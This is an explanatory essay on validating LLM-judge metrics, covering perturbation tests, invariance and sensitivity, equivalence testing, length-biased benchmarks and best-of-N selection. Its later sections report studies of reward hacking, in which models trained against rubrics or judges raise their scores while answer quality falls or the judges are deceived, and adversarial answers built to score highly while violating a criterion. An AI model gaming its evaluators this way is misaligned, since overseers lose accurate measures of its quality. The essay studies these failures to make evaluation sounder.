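High sensitivity is impressive only if the damage is hard to spot, since any reasonable judge should notice that half of a travel plan is missing. AutoMetrics uses both subtle and obvious edits, but its sensitivity range of 81.0% to 97.8% doesn't separate them. If half the edits are obvious and a metric catches all of those, an overall sensitivity of 81% means it catches only 62% of the subtle ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Reporting sensitivity to subtle and obvious edits separately would reveal this, as would checking that the obviously damaged version of an output usually scores below the subtly damaged one.

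The model that proposes the damage may also miss the same kinds of fault as the judge. If the two models are similar, the judge is likely to detect the faults that the first model proposes. If neither can detect that a description exaggerates how waterproof a jacket is, the test won't include that fault and the metric will pass despite missing it.

Ryan and colleagues say their measures draw on Campbell and Fiske's convergent and discriminant validity, but a general drop in the total score provides no discriminant evidence. The shop could collect some by damaging one quality at a time and recording how much each component of its metric changes. These invented results would support the names of three components:

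| Edit | Tone score | Keyword score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in a flat, passive voice | −1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Remove the search keywords | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Add a feature the product lacks | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

Each edit mainly lowers the score for the quality it damages. If every edit lowered all three scores by about half a point, the total would still fall every time, giving it 100% sensitivity, but the results would not show that each score measures the quality it is named after. Sai and colleagues had already designed templates to damage one quality at a time. This is difficult because adding a sentence about an invented feature, for example, may also change the tone.

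### Why the tests are still worth running

Perturbation tests take little work and require no new labels. For 30 descriptions, the shop would score 150 texts: each original, three damaged versions of it, and one equivalent version. It could run the test before anyone rated more descriptions, and again whenever it changed the judge or the prompt.

The tests are good at catching broken metrics, such as those where a scale runs backwards, a judge receives only the first part of a long text, or a program records a default score whenever it fails to read the judge's answer. These faults would also lower the correlation with human ratings, but with only 20 votes held back for testing, the team might blame a low correlation on bad luck. If the score stays the same after someone deletes half of a travel plan, the metric needs fixing whatever its tau. Passing such a crude test is only weak evidence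 that the metric is valid.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Chen and colleagues set a harder test. They look at a judge's verdict, such as pass or fail, before and after an edit, and define two probabilities:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the correct verdict

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict

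They call S invariance and R construct sensitivity. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it counts toward S or R. Changing "some" to "all" can make a claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. The criterion matters too, because rewriting a description in formal language preserves its accuracy but may ruin its tone.

A high S doesn't guarantee a high R. A judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a perfect judge has 1 for both. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every other combination is also possible, so research showing which judges ignore formatting or the order of the candidates can't establish that those judges notice real changes in quality.

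Chen and colleagues also argue against combining S and R into one number. A simple average gives 0.5 to both the judge that passes everything and the judge that changes its verdict after every edit, so a pass mark of 0.5 would accept two useless judges. But R − (1 − S), the rate of justified changes minus the rate of unjustified ones, is 0 for both useless judges and 1 for a perfect one, so their claim that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one is too strong.

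A single number can't rank imperfect judges for every use. Suppose one judge has an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.40, and another has an S of 0.80 and an R of 0.60. The first changes its verdict after 5% of harmless edits but misses 60% of harmful ones. The second misses 40% of harmful edits but changes its verdict after 20% of harmless ones. A team worried about false claims would probably prefer the second, while a team that wants consistent decisions might prefer the first.

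The pass mark also affects both probabilities. If an edit lowers a score from 4 to 3, the verdict changes with a pass mark of 3.5 but not with one of 2.5. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score and applied the pass mark themselves. They compared the judges at pass marks where S was at least 0.90, so that no judge could get a high R just by changing its verdict often.

### Seven judges and 478 edits

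The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of edit that make a claim go further. A scope edit extends it to more situations, while a strength edit makes it more certain or emphatic. Control edits change only the form. These examples are adapted from a sentence in the paper:

| Version | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
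| Original | The method may improve performance in this basin. | – |
| Scope edit | The method may improve performance in all basins. | Changes |
| Strength edit | The method improves performance in this basin. | Changes |
| Control edit | In this basin, the method may improve performance. | Stays the same |

One model wrote the edits and a second checked them. Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which sentence was the original. They marked which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and any two annotators agreed on 85% of pairs on average. The researchers kept a pair only if a majority of annotators confirmed the edit's intended effect and agreement for that type of edit was at least 75%. This left 246 of the 288 scope and strength edits and 96 of the 190 control edits.

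Many of the control edits that failed were meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim. In an early batch, the model had added phrases such as "as is often observed", which are themselves claims. Most annotators saw a change in meaning in 67% of those sentences. An automatic filter cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim, so Chen and colleagues dropped both types of lengthening edit. S therefore covers only changes in formatting, formality and word order, and may overstate how well the judges ignore length. The equivalent versions in AutoMetrics could have the same problem, since a model that tries to preserve quality can easily change it.

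The results for the seven judges were as follows:

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits | R − (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.151 |
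| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.264 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of them, missed 44% of those edits. The judges still changed their verdict almost six times as often after such edits as after harmless ones, so they could partly distinguish the two. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and the leading models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

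Claude Haiku 4.5's results also show why R should be reported with S. Inconsistent grading probably explains little of the model's high R (0.561), because its verdict changed after only 8.3% of harmless control edits. Without those edits, a reader could suspect that inconsistency explained much of it, since the model gave the same grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same sentence twice.

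Two years before Chen and colleagues' paper, Doddapaneni and colleagues tested whether judges notice damaged answers. Although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured judges' sensitivity before, their contribution is measuring both S and R for the same judges, using edits that people have confirmed.

### Scope edits and strength edits

The judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, with an average R of 0.383 compared with 0.262. The difference was 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189), and Chen and colleagues predicted its direction before taking the measurements. The difference was positive for all seven judges, although it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout.

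Results varied widely around these averages. The judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit changed "some" to "all" or strengthened a similar word, but only 21.0% of the time when it removed a hedge such as "may". Removing the conditions of a finding also counts as a strength edit, yet the judges caught it 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four types of scope edit. Grouping the edits by the kind of word they change explains the results about as well as grouping them by scope and strength, so the distinction between scope and strength may not be the reason for the difference. According to the abstract, asking a model to be accurate also affects its scope and strength errors in opposite directions, but the researchers did not measure this.

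If the shop's metric is supposed to catch exaggeration, the team should test it separately on claims such as "suits all skin types" and on claims from which a "may" or an "up to" has been removed. Testing only the first kind could make the metric look much better than it is.

### Why the two studies get such different results

AutoMetrics detected 81.0% to 97.8% of damaged outputs, while the average R of Chen and colleagues' judges was 31.9%. Several differences between the tests widen this gap, so it doesn't show that AutoMetrics is a better judge.

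The edits differ in size. Chen and colleagues changed one element of a single sentence, keeping the facts the same and changing the sentence's length by at most 10%. The strategies in AutoMetrics apply to an entire answer or travel plan and can damage it in several places.

Studies also differ in how they decide what counts as worse. Ryan and colleagues had one person check a sample from one dataset, but otherwise relied on the model to make outputs worse as instructed. An early version of Chen and colleagues' procedure kept an edit only if a model judged that the claim had become broader. The model rejected all 12 of the strength edits it checked, and each response noted the change but described it as unimportant. A test set filtered this way would contain only edits whose effect a model can already recognize, so judges would get misleadingly high results on it.

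The largest difference may be that AutoMetrics' sensitivity counts drops in score, while R counts changes of verdict. Suppose the shop's metric gives descriptions scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the shop publishes those that score at least 60. If a harmful edit lowers every score by 5 points, sensitivity is 100%, but R is only 5%, because the verdict changes only for descriptions that started between 60 and 65. R also counts changes of verdict in the wrong direction, whereas sensitivity requires a lower score.

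Which measure is more useful depends on how the shop uses the scores. If it compares two drafts and keeps the higher-scoring one, a reliable drop of 5 points is enough. If it publishes every draft that scores above a pass mark, R is more relevant, because a drop that leaves the score above the mark doesn't protect its customers. A low R doesn't prove that the judge failed to detect the edits, since its scores may have dropped too little to change the verdict. Reporting how often and how far the scores moved, along with R, would distinguish these two cases.

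### Showing that a score did not shift

Finding no significant change after harmless edits doesn't show that a metric is stable, because a small or noisy test can miss a real change. Suppose the shop paraphrases 30 descriptions and the tone score rises by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the individual changes. The 95% interval for the average change runs from −0.14 to 0.24. The change isn't significant, but the metric could still be giving paraphrased descriptions an extra 0.2 points on average.

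An equivalence test requires the team to show that the average shift is negligible. The team first chooses the largest average shift that it would consider negligible, such as 0.1 points. It then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out an upward shift of 0.1 or more and the other to rule out a downward shift of 0.1 or more. At the 5% level, the metric passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the average shift lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

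*Judging a Review by its Cover* applies both kinds of test to metrics for peer reviews. It uses 674 human reviews from two AI conferences. Language models rewrote these into 4,044 versions that kept each review's judgements and arguments but changed the wording. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 metrics meant to assess content, not style. A metric passed the equivalence test if its average score change was demonstrably smaller than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the individual changes.

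| | Demonstrated equivalence | No demonstrated equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable shift | 1 metric | 22 metrics |
| No detectable shift | 6 metrics | 0 metrics |

After rewriting, the metric in the upper left, which measures how relevant a review is to the paper, shifted by 0.012 on a five-point scale, a change that is statistically detectable but too small to matter. At the other extreme, an overall score out of 100 rose by 5.6 points. The metrics that passed mostly measure concrete content, such as the number of insights in a review, while the broad ones for depth, fairness and overall quality failed.

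Some of these shifts may be correct. A politer, better organised review can be more constructive even if it makes the same points, so a higher score for constructiveness isn't clearly a mistake. The rise of 0.38 points out of 5 for comprehensiveness is harder to defend, since the rewrites were supposed to add no content. Two annotators checked each of 50 pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that the two versions gave an author equivalent feedback.

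The passing results also warrant some caution. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, most classifications stayed the same, but four of the seven passing metrics changed classification. The tests also treat the six rewrites of a review as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For metrics from three of the four sources, the published p-values are consistent with about 1,000 pairs rather than the stated 4,044. With all 4,044 pairs, at least two more metrics would have passed.

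These results show another weakness in AutoMetrics' measure of stability, which is that it ignores the direction of each change. If the individual changes are roughly normally distributed, the overall score that rose by 5.6 points would have a stability of about 0.94. So would a score for how actionable a review is, which moved up and down by similar amounts but had almost no average shift. Only the overall score would consistently favour reviewers who polish their text with a language model.

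Equivalence tests have the opposite weakness. They measure the average shift, so they can miss large rises and falls that cancel out. The insight-count metric passed with an average change of −0.36, although rewriting a review typically changed its count by about four. The metric's noise also made the test easier to pass, because the bound was based on the spread of the metric's own changes. Passing this test supports using the metric to compare the averages of large groups of reviews, but not to grade an individual review.

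Showing equivalence takes more data than many teams expect. With a bound of 0.2 standard deviations, a test on 30 pairs can't pass even if the observed average shift is zero. The test needs at least 70 pairs to be able to pass, and about 215 to have an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero. Adding pairs takes little work because people only have to check that the edits are harmless. The team should base the bound on the decision it has to make. If the shop chooses between prompts whose average scores usually differ by 0.3 points, a shift of 0.2 could easily reverse the choice, but a shift of 0.02 would rarely matter.

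## Where agreement with people and construct validity come apart

A metric can agree with human ratings without measuring the quality it is named for, or measure that quality well but disagree with the ratings. The two kinds of evidence also diverge when a judge scores something slightly different from what the researcher intended, or when a team uses a validated score for a new purpose.

### A word counter that agrees with people

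Suppose the shop's colleagues compare 100 pairs of descriptions and choose the longer one 70 times. A metric that only counts words would agree with them on 70% of pairs, which gives a tau of 0.40, slightly higher than AutoMetrics' best result on its five main datasets. An LLM judge that matched 72% of the choices would seem to perform well, but the team couldn't tell from that figure whether it had assessed the descriptions or just favoured the longer ones.

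Chen and colleagues tested how well surface features alone predict the labels in public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. One of their predictors uses only an answer's length, another uses ten simple measures, such as the number of line breaks and the rate of hedging words, and a third uses short character sequences. Each dataset below contains pairs of answers with a label for the better one, so guessing would match 50% of labels.

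| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |

RewardBench limited the length of its better answers to stop judges from scoring higher by preferring long ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer now matches 59.7% of the labels. RM-Bench did best because it presents its answers in three styles, so style is a poor clue to the label.

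To express how much a dataset can reveal about a judge, Chen and colleagues define its validation power:

validation power = human ceiling − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

The human ceiling is how well people match the labels. If a second group of the shop's colleagues matched 75% of the first group's choices, validation power would be 5 percentage points, the difference between that 75% and the word counter's 70%. Chen and colleagues also correct both figures for chance. When validation power is near zero, even a judge that agrees with the labels as well as people do may have used only surface form.

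The audit should be read with some caution because sequences of up to five characters can spell out short words, which reveal a little content to the third predictor. Chen and colleagues present the labels as much easier to predict from pairs than from single answers, but this difference is partly due to a change of scale. After correction for chance, the best predictor scores 0.35 on MT-Bench's pairs and 0.30 on its single answers, and on RewardBench it does worse with pairs than with single answers.

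The MT-Bench result could mean that its votes are a poor test of judges, because a judge can match two-thirds of them without assessing the answers. It could also mean that people really do prefer longer answers and the votes record that preference correctly. Chen and colleagues can't tell which interpretation is right. They had expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface form than labels that come from how a pair was built, and the result counts against that.

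Even if voters really do prefer longer answers, they may be rewarding the fact that longer answers often cover more. The shop could test this by padding some descriptions without adding information and asking colleagues to compare them with the originals. If colleagues choose the padded versions, they like length itself.

A team can also learn more from its existing labels by checking where the judge agrees with them. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the surface predictor matches the labels on 67 and the judge matches them on 75. If the judge gets 50 of those 67 right and 25 of the other 33, it is right about three-quarters of the time in both groups, so its success doesn't depend on the surface cues. If it gets all 67 right but only 8 of the other 33, its overall agreement is still 75%, but it has mostly followed the surface cues.

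Agreement can also be high simply because nearly all the labels are the same. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a judge that matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105 responses (97%) when assessing whether a description was faithful. The judge had called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones and its kappa would be 0.

### When raters miss what the metric catches

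Suppose that 20 of 100 descriptions contain a false claim about the product, and the shop's colleagues notice 5 of them. A metric for accuracy fails 18 of the 20, including those 5, and passes every accurate description. It agrees with the colleagues on 87 descriptions, while a metric that passed everything would agree with them on 95. Choosing between the two by agreement would therefore favor the metric that detects no false claims.

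The team can't discover this from the ratings, because a metric that failed the same 5 descriptions and reported errors in 13 accurate ones would also agree with the colleagues on 87. The team needs a better reference than the ratings to tell whether a metric finds real errors or raises false alarms.

One way to get reference verdicts is to build them into the test. Zhu assembled 210 answers to science questions from prepared statements, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known before any person or model read the answers. The resulting text is artificial, and the method suits facts better than style.

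For real descriptions, the shop could ask an expert to settle the 13 disputed cases using the manufacturer's specifications, without knowing which verdict came from the metric. If the expert confirms the false claims, the raters' mistakes caused the low agreement. But reviewing only disputes can't reveal the two errors that the metric and the raters both missed. Even if the expert also checked 30 of the 87 undisputed descriptions at random, the chance of finding at least one of those errors would be only 57%.

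Experts can settle a disagreement when there is a fact to check, such as whether a jacket has a hood. On a question of taste, such as whether the jacket's description is too playful, another expert may only add another opinion, as in the TASTE study. The shop can settle that kind of dispute by writing a rule, but this decides what quality means without showing who was right.

*SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written literature surveys, found that its rubric matched expert judgements of content less well than judgements of outline or references. The paper's preferred explanation is that the rubric is sound and that section titles and headings influenced the experts. Annotators who compared rubrics chose the benchmark's own content rubric 88.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, which gives this explanation some support. But a judge can still apply badly the criteria that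 people endorse. Removing the headings and asking the experts again would test the explanation, but *SurveyLens* leaves that to future work.

### An accurate answer to a different question

In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), the judge did roughly what its prompt asked, but the result was misleading. Teams of three AI agents planned trips together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Rodrigues tested whether sending every agent's messages to its teammates would spread such errors.

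The judge compared each output with six facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. With broadcasting, the share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this as evidence that errors were spreading from agent to agent, a conclusion he had already published from an earlier version of the experiment.

But in many of the flagged outputs, the agent had noticed its teammate's mistake and reported it, as in "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues therefore had three other models relabel the saved outputs, separating wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else.

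| Share of facts | No messages | Broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |

Errors that agents stated as their own showed no sign of increasing (the 95% interval for the change is −0.046 to 0.004). According to the majority of the new judges, 49 of the 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the wrong destination attributed it to another source, and none adopted it. Rodrigues has withdrawn the original claim.

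A check against human ratings might not have caught the problem, because people given the same instruction, to flag anything incompatible with the facts, would probably have flagged the same sentences. When Rodrigues counted both kinds of wrong value together, the new judges agreed with the original one fairly well (kappa 0.71). The mistake was treating the original judge's output as a count of hallucinations.

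This error biased the comparison. Agents can report a teammate's mistake only if they see it, and broadcasting lets them see it, so broadcasting increased the number of misplaced flags. If agents had reported their teammates' mistakes equally often in both conditions, the misplaced flags would have raised both rates by the same amount and cancelled in the difference. Running more trials would have narrowed the interval around the estimate without removing the bias.

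The bias also favours worse behaviour. Anyone using the original score to compare agents would choose one that ignored its teammate's mistake over one that pointed it out.

The corrected figures also have weaknesses. They come from models, human labels for 120 of the outputs are still pending, and the broadcast condition had only 10 trials. In a later experiment with 40 trials per condition, broadcasting lowered the rate of errors that agents stated as their own by 0.051 when both judges had to find the error, but raised it by 0.016 when one judge was enough. The direction of any real effect is therefore uncertain, though both changes are far smaller than the original 0.265.

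### Choosing the best of several answers

A correlation measured for one use of a metric may not hold for another, even when the metric and the outputs are the same. In best-of-N selection, a common example, a system writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 overall with the reference scores supplied with the data, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

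Choosing the answer the judge ranked highest out of four captured only 21.0% of the possible gain over choosing at random. If random choices averaged 60 in quality and the best answers averaged 80, the judge's choices would average 64.2. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for chance.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in both sets of scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, lay between prompts. From these figures, one can work out how much of the 0.47 comes from telling answers to the same prompt apart:

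0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

Ties added to the problem, because the judge gave the same score to 67% of the pairs it had to separate. It could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the gain it captured from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. However, that set included some easy comparisons, and direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget.

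Newer judges may do much better. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and captured 69% of the gain. But all five judges in that test had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, so the overall figure made each one look better than it was. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality, and Landesberg uses them as supplied.

### Optimising an agent with AutoMetrics

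An optimiser produces new answers in response to the score, whereas selection leaves the answers unchanged. Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics with an optimiser on τ-bench, where an AI agent helps simulated airline customers. They used the optimiser GEPA to revise the agent's prompt based on feedback from the airline metric mentioned earlier, which they had built from attempts at 25 training tasks. For comparison, they also ran GEPA with the true reward, which records whether the agent completed the task correctly.

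| Agent | Share of test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.60 |
| Optimised with the true reward | 0.680 ± 0.11 |
| Optimised with AutoMetrics | 0.720 ± 0.06 |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AutoMetrics can match or exceed a verifiable reward. A strength of their design is that they evaluated each agent by the true reward rather than the metric, so an agent that had only learned to score well on the metric would have shown no improvement.

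But the test is too small to support the conclusion. With 25 test tasks, 0.72 is 18 tasks, 0.68 is 17 and 0.60 is 15, so AutoMetrics' advantage over the true reward is one task. If the margins are 95% intervals, the difference of 0.04 has an interval of about −0.09 to 0.17, so AutoMetrics could be clearly worse than the true reward or much better.

The improvement over the original agent is statistically significant across five trials, but repeated trials on the same tasks can't show how the agents would do on new ones. If the optimised agent had completed three more tasks and lost none, a sign test over tasks would give a p-value of 0.25. The result is encouraging and shows that optimising against a generated metric doesn't always make an agent worse.

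It also provides little evidence about human ratings, because Ryan and colleagues fitted this metric to the true reward. The true reward is correct by definition, but a metric fitted to votes also picks up the voters' mistakes and habits, which an optimiser can exploit.

### Training that raises the score and lowers the quality

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a metric than prompt revision does, because it repeatedly adjusts the model itself to score higher. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy medical rubrics. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same group of leading models without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The paper's explanation is that such failures come from what a rubric leaves out, since a model can include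 every listed point while its answers become less precise, relevant and concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same split in medical consultations. Training raised rubric coverage by five points, but appropriateness, which the reward didn't include, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judges without the rubric again preferred the untrained model. A judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a smaller loss, so a team that checks its work with such a judge may underestimate the damage.

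A total rubric score can also rise during training while some of the qualities within it decline, as Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) observed in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. Models favoured the qualities that many criteria covered. This is a concern for AutoMetrics' travel metric, where two nearly identical criteria for local culture carry 43% of the weight. An optimiser could gain more by adding another food market than by making the schedule practical.

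Teams can watch for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treats a wide gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models learned to write answers that deceived other judges as well as the one they were trained against, and so did well on a popular benchmark.

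In all of these studies, the main evidence that quality had fallen came from LLM judges. A judge without a rubric has its own biases and might, for example, score a thorough answer too low, so the evidence that quality fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

### Predicting preferences and resisting manipulation

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with people and resistance to manipulation for the same rubrics. They compared six methods that write general-purpose rubrics, five from human preferences and one, AgentEval, from a description of the task. For each rubric, they measured how well three judges agreed with one another and how often a judge using that rubric predicted which of two answers people preferred.

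To test whether the metric could be fooled, one model wrote answers for each criterion that were meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose, such as a confident reply that invents a refund policy. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which didn't see the scores, judged whether each answer actually violated that purpose. An attack succeeded if the answer scored at least 7 out of 10 and the third model confirmed the violation.

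| Method | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Preferences predicted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 30% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that, before repair, no method is reliable, robust and good at predicting preferences all at once. AgentEval comes closer than that suggests, with the highest agreement between judges, the second-lowest rate of successful attacks, and a prediction rate within half a point of the best. The conclusion holds in absolute terms, since a rubric is hardly robust when a third of attacks on it succeed, but the table doesn't show that a team must give up one quality to get another.

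More importantly, the prediction rate is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. AgentEval and AutoRule predict preferences equally well, yet attacks succeed against one 33% of the time and against the other 50%. Roy and colleagues also rewrote PReMISE's criteria to close loopholes, for example by stating what a judge should not reward. Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but measuring only agreement with people would have missed this improvement because the prediction rate barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%.

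The attack rates are approximate. When three people checked the exploits that the third model had confirmed, a majority of them agreed with its judgment in 72.7% of cases. A stronger attacker might also find loopholes that this one missed. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model against any of the rubrics, so they haven't shown that a lower attack rate leads to better training.

### Whether predicting human ratings is enough

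Some teams only want to know what people would say about an output. They will think construct validity doesn't matter to them, and that a metric is good enough if it predicts human ratings, whatever it measures.

The view assumes that people's approval is what the team ultimately cares about, and that the outputs and comparisons in the test resemble those in use. It also assumes that using the score doesn't change the outputs in ways that break the relationship between the score and the ratings, and that nobody relies on the names of the score or its parts.

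These conditions are often met. A metric that predicts approval is enough if the shop wants to know whether approval fell last month and the same system is still writing the same kind of description. Landesberg likewise accepts overall agreement as a check for many comparisons of whole models, but not for choosing among answers to one prompt.

Defenders of prediction can also explain some of the failures above as failures of prediction. Landesberg's judge predicted the reference well across prompts but poorly within them, so the remedy is to measure prediction within prompts. If people dislike an optimiser's outputs, new ratings will show it. Defenders can add that construct evidence relies on people too, since Chen and colleagues needed annotators to check their edits.

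That is a strong defence, but people can rate an optimiser's outputs only after it has produced them, and by then the team may have spent its budget on a flawed score. Edits and deliberate attacks can expose a loophole beforehand. They also require easier human judgements. Deciding whether one changed word makes a claim false is a narrower task than rating a whole description from 1 to 5, and length or layout is less likely to influence the answer.

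More ratings also can't help when the raters are wrong or are asked the wrong question. If colleagues overlook false claims, a metric that predicts their ratings perfectly will miss the same claims. If they flag every mention of a wrong destination, such a metric will repeat Rodrigues's mistake. A team needs evidence other than ratings for accuracy, safety and any other quality that people can misjudge.

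Gathering full construct evidence, including a set of edits, adjudicated disputes and separate measures of each quality, would cost a small company more than its metric is worth and still leave some doubt about what "good" means. If the company uses the score only to track approval, new ratings are a better use of the money.

A team that optimises against the score should at least have people compare descriptions from before and after the optimisation, without telling them which is which or how the metric scored each one. Sixty pairs would show how often people prefer the new version to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large gain or loss but not to confirm a small improvement.
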